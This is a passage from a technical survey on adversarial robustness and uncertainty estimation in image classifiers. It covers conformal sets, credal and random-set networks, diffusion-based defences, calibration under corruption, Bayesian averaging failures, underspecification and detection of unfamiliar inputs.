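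One can also keep the small ordinary sets and calculate how badly an attack could damage them. Massena and colleagues use additional labelled examples to bound the coverage under attack, for all attack sizes at once. They found that a similar bound by Gendler and colleagues contained an error, which a later paper had repeated. Users can learn from this approach how far to trust the sets, but it does not restore the missing labels.

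Another way to keep the sets small is to weaken the guarantee. Zargarbashi and Bojchevski describe work by Ghosh and colleagues (2023) that guarantees coverage on average over the ball instead of for the worst change in it. Like Robey and colleagues' probabilistic robustness, this guarantee protects against random noise much better than against an attacker.

Under the proven guarantees, no attack within the stated radius, adaptive or otherwise, can reduce coverage below the target. Testing with adaptive attacks does matter for measured results, such as Zargarbashi and Bojchevski's observation that smoothed sets lose coverage more slowly than ordinary ones even without a lowered threshold. *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (2025) tests such sets with an attack designed for smoothed scores, which is stronger against them than ordinary projected gradient descent.

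An attacker may instead try to make the sets too large to be useful. *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness with Conformal Prediction* (2025) presents an attack that maximises a smooth approximation of the set's size. A coverage guarantee does not prevent this, because adding labels can only raise coverage. Unlike a refusal, a robust conformal set usually contains the right answer, but it singles that answer out only when the network is already stable enough to exclude the other labels.

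### Credal sets and random-set networks

A *credal set* is a set of probability distributions that a learner uses to express ignorance, instead of choosing a single distribution. If a disease affects 10% of patients at one hospital and 30% at another, a learner that does not know where the next patient will come from can use the whole range from 10% to 30%. A Bayesian learner would have to decide how plausible each value in the range is.

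In *Credal Learning Theory* (2024), Caprio, Sultana and colleagues extended risk bounds to this setting. Several training sets, possibly from different distributions, determine a credal set $\mathcal P$. In the simplest case, the hypothesis class is finite and contains a perfect predictor. Empirical risk minimisation on a sample from any $P$ in $\mathcal P$ then satisfies

$$\Pr\big[R_P(\hat h)\le\epsilon^*(\delta)\big]\ge1-\delta ,$$

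where $\epsilon^*$ depends on $\delta$ and on the extreme points of $\mathcal P$. The learner thus has one bound that covers every distribution in the set. But the bound does not apply to a third hospital where the disease affects half of the patients.

The same limitation applies when inputs are attacked. A credal set built from collections of ordinary photographs will not contain the distribution that an attacker creates by moving every input to the nearby point where the loss is highest. One could enlarge the credal set to include every distribution within some Wasserstein distance of the training data. Minimising the worst-case risk over that set is distributionally robust optimisation, so it has the same advantages and drawbacks.

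Manchingal's thesis *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) develops *random-set networks*, single classifiers whose outputs define credal sets. A random-set network assigns weight to sets of classes as well as to single classes. Suppose it gives 0.5 to {cat}, 0.3 to {cat, dog} and 0.2 to {cat, dog, frog}. The 0.3 supports "cat or dog" without dividing the weight between them. The probability of "cat" is therefore at least 0.5, and could be as high as 1 if all the shared weight belongs to "cat". The range is 0 to 0.5 for "dog" and 0 to 0.2 for "frog". The width of these ranges measures epistemic uncertainty.

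To choose one label, the network divides each set's weight equally among its members, which gives "cat" 0.72, "dog" 0.22 and "frog" 0.07. Ten classes have 1,024 possible subsets and a hundred classes have about $10^{30}$, so the network uses only a limited number of them. One of Manchingal's experiments on CIFAR-10 uses 20 sets with more than one class.

The thesis claims better robustness than traditional approaches, but the attacks it illustrates are weak. It compares the random-set network's confidence with that of an ordinary convolutional network on handwritten digits altered by the fast gradient sign method. The changes are at most 0.05 per pixel, whereas Goodfellow and colleagues used 0.25 with the same method. This single-step method only raises the loss, so it is not an adaptive attack on the credal set. Feng and colleagues' detection tests showed how misleading such non-adaptive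 attacks can be.

A random-set output can represent ignorance that a softmax cannot, but its form does not force the network to express ignorance on attacked images. The network still computes the weights in that output from the input, so an attacker with access to the network can try to move all the weight onto one wrong class, which would make the answer wrong and the ranges narrow. A convincing test would attack the network with repeated steps towards that goal and report how often it gave the right label, and how wide its ranges were when it did not.

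### Classifying with a model of each class

An ordinary classifier learns $p(y\mid x)$ directly. A *generative classifier* learns how the inputs in each class are distributed and applies Bayes' rule,

$$p(y\mid x)=\frac{p(x\mid y)\,p(y)}{\sum_{y'}p(x\mid y')\,p(y')} .$$

If all classes are equally common, a generative classifier picks the class with the highest $p(x\mid y)$. It can also refuse to classify an input with low density under every class.

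Suppose, for example, that two classes of numbers are normally distributed around $-1$ and $+1$ with a standard deviation of 0.5. At $x=10$ the log-odds for the second class are 80, so the classifier is practically certain. But the second class's density there is only $e^{-162}$ of its peak, so a generative classifier can detect that neither class fits the input. This lets it abstain but does not correct the label, which is the same as that of an ordinary classifier with the correct $p(y\mid x)$.

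A classifier can be fragile even if it models every class correctly, and the density of an attacked input may not reveal the attack. The exact Bayesian learner in Schmidt and colleagues' Gaussian model is a generative classifier, since it compares the two classes' distributions, and an attack reduces its accuracy from 99% to 50%. In 3,072 dimensions, the squared distance from an ordinary input to its class centre, in units of the noise variance, has a mean of 3,072 and a standard deviation of 78. The attack raises the mean by only 5.4, which is far too little to notice.

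In 2018, Schott, Rauber and colleagues built an early generative classifier for handwritten digits, in the same work that exposed the weaknesses of Mądry and colleagues' network. The classifier had a separate *variational autoencoder* for each digit. Such a model compresses an image into a short list of numbers, the latent code, and reconstructs the image from it. To classify a new image, the classifier searched each model's latent codes for the one that best explained the image, then chose the digit whose model explained it best. Schott and colleagues also designed an attack specifically for their classifier. The work made generative classification look promising, but digits are much easier to model than photographs.

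### Diffusion models

Later work on photographs uses *diffusion models*, which generate images by learning to remove noise. To classify an image, one adds noise to it and uses the model to predict that noise given each label in turn. One then picks the label with the smallest average error, because a weighted average of this error gives a bound on $\log p(x\mid y)$. The procedure is slow because a plain version with 1,000 classes and 100 noise samples needs 100,000 network evaluations per image.

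An attacker who wants the exact gradient has to compute it through all of those evaluations, and the random noise changes the gradient each time. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) notes that both the computation and the randomness make diffusion-based defences difficult to evaluate. A defence can then easily look robust only because the attack was weak.

Researchers have examined this problem most closely for *purification*, which adds noise to a possibly attacked image, removes the noise with a diffusion model and passes the result to an ordinary classifier. The original study of DiffPure, a purification method, reported a robust accuracy of 70.64% on CIFAR-10. A later evaluation reported 45.83%, and another evaluation, which fixed the random choices so that the attacker could account for them, reported 16.8%.

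The 16.8% figure may understate the protection in use, because a real attacker may be unable to predict the random choices. But it suggests that much of the protection came from randomness rather than from moving attacked images back to their original class. These results do not cover classifiers that compare $p(x\mid y)$, but the same two difficulties affect them, so evaluating them requires taking gradients through the whole computation and averaging them over many noise samples.

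Another approach keeps a trained diffusion model fixed and trains a small classifier on its internal features. Unlike a generative classifier, this does not compare the classes' densities. *Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers* (2025) reports 71% to 82% accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images and up to 56% under AutoAttack, without adversarial training. A vision transformer in the same comparison reached 97.88% on ordinary images but fell almost to zero under most attacks.

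*Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) re-examined a method of this kind and found that it relied heavily on randomness at test time. Its robust accuracy fell substantially when the attack averaged gradients over that randomness, and it was less robust than adversarial training. The paper instead uses diffusion models during adversarial training, both to supply synthetic images and to guide the classifier's internal features. Each use improved robustness on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet without slowing the finished classifier. The main evaluation used AutoAttack. Synthetic images also helped Bartoldson and colleagues' network reach the top of the CIFAR-10 leaderboard, so the evidence currently supports using diffusion models to generate training data more than using them to replace the classifier.

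### Empty regions in a latent space

A generative model can also flag suspicious inputs to a separate classifier. Glazunov (2025), in *Towards Robust Deep Learning*, a thesis at Delft University of Technology, uses variational autoencoders for this purpose. He found that adversarial examples and images unlike the training data both tend to receive latent codes in "holes", regions of the latent space that ordinary images leave empty. He used this finding to develop scores that separate ordinary images, unfamiliar images and two kinds of adversarial example.

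The finding comes from a model that learned the inputs rather than the labels, and it supports the idea that adversarial inputs lie where the training data contain little information. The idea cannot hold for every adversarial example, because Stutz and colleagues found some on the data manifold. The scores can identify a suspicious image but not what it shows, so a system that relies on them must refuse the image or send it to a person.

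How many attacked images would get past the alarm depends on whether the attacker knows about it. The thesis discusses several standard attacks that change a classifier's label, including the fast gradient sign method and a stronger attack by Carlini and Wagner. An attacker who knows about the alarm would also try to keep the latent code in a region that ordinary images fill. The autoencoder's encoder is a deep network, so small changes to the image may move the code there. Goldwasser and colleagues cite a 2017 study in which Carlini and Wagner bypassed all ten of the other adversarial-example detectors they examined.

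## Tests on shifted and unfamiliar data

Most of the unusual inputs a network receives in use do not come from an attacker. A lens gets dirty, a hospital buys a different scanner, or someone photographs an animal that belongs to none of the training classes. Three properties need separate tests: whether the network stays accurate when images are degraded or come from a new source, whether its confidence falls along with its accuracy, and whether its predictions are uncertain for objects of unknown classes. Success on one test does not guarantee success on the others. For example, one Bayesian network performed better than every other method compared on ordinary images and recognised unknown classes slightly better than an ensemble did, but came last on corrupted images.

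### Calibration under corruption

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), Ovadia, Nado and colleagues ran an early large comparison of uncertainty estimates on shifted data. They trained networks on clean CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images, then tested them on images altered in 16 ways, such as by adding noise or blur, at five intensities each.

One of the methods was *temperature scaling*, which divides all of a trained network's scores by a constant $T$, chosen on ordinary held-out images, before the softmax. This does not change the predicted labels. The table gives the median and upper quartile of the expected calibration error across the altered test sets.

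| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| Variational inference | 0.064 | 0.187 | – | – |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

Every method got worse as the corruption grew stronger, but the ensemble held up best and was also the most accurate. Extra capacity does not explain this, because single networks with twice as many filters did no better under medium or strong corruption. An ensemble of five networks gave most of the benefit.

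Temperature scaling works poorly under shift because it divides by a constant that stays fixed when accuracy changes. Suppose a two-class network gives every prediction log-odds of 4, a confidence of 0.98, but is right only 88% of the time. Dividing the log-odds by $T=2$ lowers the confidence to 0.88, which calibrates the network. If corruption then lowers the original log-odds to 3 and the accuracy to 65%, the rescaled confidence is 0.82, 17 points too high.

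The ranking of methods depends partly on the data. Ovadia and colleagues also predicted clicks on online advertisements and simulated a shift by replacing categories at random. The median calibration error was 0.097 for the uncorrected network, 0.100 for the ensemble and 0.113 for temperature scaling, which is meant to reduce the error. Variational inference did best on rotated and shifted handwritten digits, but the team could not get it to work well on ImageNet, so results on digits do not reliably predict results on photographs. The networks are also old by now, and the 2021 study mentioned earlier found that calibration deteriorates more slowly in newer families.

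### Why Bayesian averaging can lose accuracy

Variational inference only approximates the Bayesian posterior, so its failures may come from the approximation rather than the posterior itself. *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* removed much of this ambiguity by running Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on a 20-layer network for CIFAR-10, which took more than 60 million ordinary passes over the training data. By a standard convergence test, three independent runs agreed on about 91% of the predicted probabilities, although some of the weights had clearly not converged.

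This network was more accurate than an ensemble of 50 networks on ordinary test images, but it was the worst of the methods compared on corrupted images. When the corruption was severe, a single ordinary network did better. Under the strongest pixelation, it classified 44% of images correctly, compared with 69% for ordinary training.

Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021), in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, found the same pattern in smaller networks. On digits with added fog or brightness, one Bayesian convolutional network did no better than guessing, while an ensemble stayed above 90% accuracy. They traced the problem to weights that the training data do not constrain.

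In the standard set of handwritten digits, the pixels near the border are always black, with value zero. A first-layer weight $w$ on such a pixel always multiplies zero, so it cannot affect the likelihood. If the prior treats $w$ as independent of the other weights $v$, then

$$p(w,v\mid D)\propto p(D\mid v)\,p(v)\,p(w),$$

and the posterior for $w$ equals its prior. Every network in the Bayesian average has a random weight there. Ordinary training with a penalty on large weights sets $w$ to zero instead, because that lowers the penalty and costs nothing.

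To see the damage, suppose that ten hidden units read a border pixel of brightness $x$, and that the log-odds of the correct label on some image are

$$3-\sum_{j=1}^{10}\max\{0,\,-1+w_jx\}.$$

At $x=0$ all ten units are off and the confidence is 0.95. With every $w_j$ set to zero, it stays at 0.95 whatever the pixel's value. Now let each $w_j$ be random, for simplicity $2$ or $-2$ with equal probability. At $x=1$, about half the units switch on and subtract 1 each, so the log-odds average $-2$. The averaged prediction gives the correct label a probability of 0.20.

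The positive and negative weights do not cancel, because the output of a unit with a negative weight can't go below zero. In the earlier toy example, where an unconstrained weight entered the log-odds directly, averaging lowered the confidence but kept the right label. Izmailov and colleagues also note that models linear in their parameters, such as Bayesian linear regression, usually don't have this problem.

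Always-black pixels are the simplest case. If two neighbouring pixels were equal in every training image, the data would constrain the sum of their weights but not the difference, and noise that made the pixels unequal would let that random difference affect the output. The same holds for any fixed linear relation among the inputs. In a convolutional network, the relation must hold within every small patch the filters read.

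Izmailov and colleagues tested this by adding noise along particular directions in the space of digit images. Noise along the 50 directions in which the training images vary least harmed the Bayesian network's performance but hardly affected the ordinary network's, while the two were about equally robust to noise along the 50 directions of greatest variation. The theory also fits the results for different types of corruption. Bayesian networks performed badly under noise, which breaks linear relations between pixels, but were competitive when digits were rotated or shifted, which mostly preserves those relations.

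A deep ensemble avoids the problem because each member is trained with the usual penalty on its weights, which keeps unused weights close to zero. Without the penalty, those weights would keep their random starting values, as in Young's linear model of ensembles.

The training data do not show whether a border pixel matters, so Bayesian inference is not really making a mistake here. A standard Gaussian prior assumes that a border pixel matters as much as a central one, whereas penalised training acts as if it does not matter at all. For noisy digits, the second assumption happens to be right. If the border did carry information about the label, an ordinary network would ignore it and be confidently wrong. Accuracy on corrupted data therefore tests the prior as much as the inference.

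As a remedy, Izmailov and colleagues propose a prior that gives the first-layer weights a variance of $\alpha\sigma_i^2+\epsilon$ along each principal direction of the training inputs, where $\sigma_i^2$ is the variance of the data in that direction and $\epsilon$ is tiny. This keeps the weights close to zero along directions in which the training inputs do not vary. With this prior, Bayesian networks became competitive with ensembles on several shifts, including one from CIFAR-10 to photographs from another collection. They still did worse than a single ordinary network on images with altered contrast.

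### Equal test scores, different behaviour

A network's random starting weights can affect how it performs on shifted data even when they make no visible difference on ordinary data. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure *underspecified* if it can return many predictors that score equally well on data like the training data.

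In the standard epidemic model, infections early in an outbreak grow at a rate $\beta-1/D$, where $\beta$ is the transmission rate and $D$ is how long a person stays infectious. The early data determine only this difference. For example, $\beta=1.2$ and $D=1$ give a growth rate of 0.2 per day, and so do $\beta=0.3$ and $D=10$. But the first pair implies that about 1.5% of the population will be infected at the peak, and the second implies 30%. The forecast therefore depends on the starting values used to fit the model.

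D'Amour and colleagues looked for the same effect in image classifiers. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard network, on ImageNet, changing only the random seed. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger network, from a single version pre-trained on 300 million images. The table shows mean accuracy in per cent, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets. The corruptions are at full strength. ObjectNet contains photographs of familiar objects in unusual positions and settings.

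| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 51.5 (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

Copies of the same network with nearly equal accuracy on ordinary images differ by several percentage points on pixelated ones. Accuracy on ordinary images barely predicted accuracy on corrupted ones, so one cannot pick the better copies in advance.

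The effect also appeared in models built for practical use. Ten versions of a network that detects eye disease varied more on images from a new type of camera than on the ordinary test set. Two of them had similar calibration on the familiar cameras but clearly different calibration on the new one. D'Amour and colleagues also made 100 versions of BERT, a pre-trained language model, to rate how similar two sentences are. The versions' agreement with human ratings ranged only from 0.87 to 0.90, but the correlation between their gender associations for professions and the share of women in those professions ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

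Procedural uncertainty, the variation that comes from the seed and similar choices, can therefore be very small on an ordinary test set but substantial on other data. It explains little of the loss of accuracy, however. Pixelation lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by an average of 56 percentage points, while the standard deviation between seeds was 2.4. Nearly all of that loss is common to the 50 copies, so it must come from something they share, such as the architecture, the training method or the data.

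Two copies of ResNet-50 disagreed on about 24.5% of ordinary images of the classes that ObjectNet covers and on about 50.9% of ObjectNet images, so disagreement within an ensemble does rise here as accuracy falls. But the two copies still agreed on 49.1% of the ObjectNet images, and both can have been right on at most 25.9%. A typical pair therefore gave the same wrong label on at least 23% of the images, and disagreement cannot detect these shared errors.

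### Confidence far from the training data

A corrupted photograph still has a correct label among the known classes, but for an object of an unknown class, the best a classifier can do is be unsure. The most common activation function, $\max\{0,z\}$, makes this harder. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that networks built from it, known as ReLU networks, become arbitrarily confident as the input moves far enough from the training data in almost any direction.

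Such a network divides the input space into finitely many convex regions and is linear on each. Take an input $x$ and multiply it by a growing number $\alpha$. Since the regions are convex, the path cannot leave one and come back to it later, so beyond some distance it stays in a single region. There the score of class $k$ is

$$f_k(\alpha x)=\alpha\,v_k^\top x+a_k$$

for some fixed $v_k$ and $a_k$. Unless two classes have exactly the same slope, one class pulls ahead and its lead grows without limit. If the lead over the only other class is $0.5\alpha$, the confidence is 0.62 at $\alpha=1$ and 0.99995 at $\alpha=20$. Temperature scaling with $T=2$ merely postpones the second figure to $\alpha=40$. Hein and colleagues also proved that the confidence of a radial basis function network, the kind that Goodfellow and colleagues found to be unsure of its mistakes, approaches an even split between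 the classes far from the data.

The theorem does not strictly apply to images, because pixel values have a maximum. In practice, though, images need not be scaled far to produce high confidence. Scaling random noise images by a factor of 8.1 was typically enough to bring a CIFAR-10 network to 99.9% confidence, and a factor of 1.5 was typically enough for a network trained on digits. After Hein and colleagues clipped the scaled images back to the valid pixel range, more than 98% still received a confidence above 95%.

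### Recognising unknown classes

Real images of unknown classes are less extreme. Hein and colleagues' ordinary CIFAR-10 network had an average confidence of 0.95 on its own test images and 0.80 on photographs of house numbers, so confidence carries some information. The usual measure of detection is the *AUROC*, the probability that a random unfamiliar input looks more suspicious than a random familiar one. Chance is 0.5. *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* gives these values for CIFAR-10 classifiers:

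| Method | Unfamiliar images from CIFAR-100 | House numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 0.857 | 0.881 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.853 | 0.853 |
| ODIN | 0.858 | 0.967 |
| Mahalanobis method | 0.882 | 0.991 |

The last two methods were designed for detection. ODIN shifts each image slightly towards higher confidence and then rescales the softmax, while the Mahalanobis method is the feature-distance measure from Mucsányi and colleagues' benchmark. Both methods are far better than the other two at detecting house numbers, but all four perform similarly on CIFAR-100, whose images resemble those of CIFAR-10. ODIN's figures may overstate its performance because, as Hein and colleagues point out, its designers used different settings for each unfamiliar dataset.

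The Bayesian network in this table is the same one that did worst under corruption. Random weights on unused directions may even help it detect unfamiliar inputs, since they make the sampled networks disagree about them, but nobody has shown that this explains the Bayesian network's small lead over the ensemble.

The results are weaker on data other than photographs. Ovadia and colleagues trained classifiers on DNA sequences from ten classes of bacteria and tested them on a mix of those classes and 60 unknown ones. Even with the best method, fewer than 65% of the predictions made with a confidence of at least 0.9 were correct.

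Manchingal claims that random-set networks detect unfamiliar data better than traditional approaches. In one example from the thesis, the network's uncertainty about a handwritten 3 is low when the digit is rotated by up to 30 degrees either way and high beyond that. This is sensible behaviour, but a single digit is weak evidence. Manchingal also adapts the method to the language model Llama 2, so that the model assigns belief to sets of possible next tokens, and trains it on two question-answering datasets. Good results on unfamiliar images may not hold under attack, as Feng and colleagues' detectors showed.

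### Natural and adversarial robustness

In the lecture slides *Robust Machine Learning*, Bouniot (2026) calls adversarial robustness a worst-case notion and uncertainty quantification a probabilistic one. In the earlier linear example, plainly visible noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 typically moves the score by only about 0.055, a small fraction of the change a barely visible attack causes. A model can therefore be accurate under heavy noise and still fail completely under attack.

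A guarantee of adversarial robustness covers only some shifts in the data. If a network withstands every change of up to $8/255$ in each pixel value, it also withstands random changes of that size. But the guarantee does not cover brightening an image by a fifth of the full range, which changes every value by $51/255$.

Measurements on the same networks support this. Robey and colleagues' probabilistically robust network withstood random changes but not attacks, and Hein and colleagues provide a similar comparison for detection. They retrained their networks with noise images in half of each batch, training them to give low confidence on noise. For a second version, they used an attack to change each noise image by up to 0.3 per pixel, in the way that most raised the network's confidence, and trained the network to give low confidence on the result. Neither version was trained on attacked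 photographs. The table gives the AUROC for using confidence to distinguish various inputs from ordinary CIFAR-10 test images.

| Inputs to detect | Ordinary training | Trained on noise | Trained on attacked noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 0.850 | 0.978 | 0.981 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.856 | 0.850 | 0.852 |
| Noise | 0.827 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Attacked noise | 0.035 | 0.032 | 0.999 |
| Attacked CIFAR-10 test images | 0.034 | 0.014 | 0.512 |

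Training on plain noise made the network much better at detecting house numbers but slightly worse at detecting attacked photographs, where its detection was already far worse than chance. Its average confidence on the attacked photographs was 1.000. Training on attacked noise lowered that to 0.633 but raised detection only to chance. Neither kind of training improved detection of CIFAR-100 images, so even among natural images, progress on one kind of unfamiliar input did not carry over to another.

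The attacks on photographs could change each pixel value by up to 0.1, about three times the usual $8/255$, so smaller attacks might give a milder result. The comparison also covers only detection, not how often each network labelled an attacked image correctly.

D'Amour and colleagues' analysis of a simplified network suggests one reason why performance on natural shifts may fail to predict performance under attack. The network has random, fixed first-layer weights, and training adjusts only the last layer. Adding one small constant shift to all test inputs, chosen to harm one particular network, roughly tripled that network's error but had very little effect on another network with different random weights and the same ordinary error. A test that chooses its shift without reference to the network would probably miss such a weakness. Attacks on real image classifiers transfer between networks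 much more often than this, at least at larger sizes, so this shift resembles Crawford and colleagues' adversarial bugs more than attacks on shared features.

An ordinary digit classifier that gives the border pixels no weight cannot be fooled through them, yet Szegedy and colleagues' attacks on digit classifiers succeeded every time. Attacks on such a classifier must work through pixels that vary in the training images. This rules out only the crudest form of the uncertainty hypothesis, in which the attacker exploits pixels that never changed in training. An attack could still combine the values of varying pixels in ways that no training image does.
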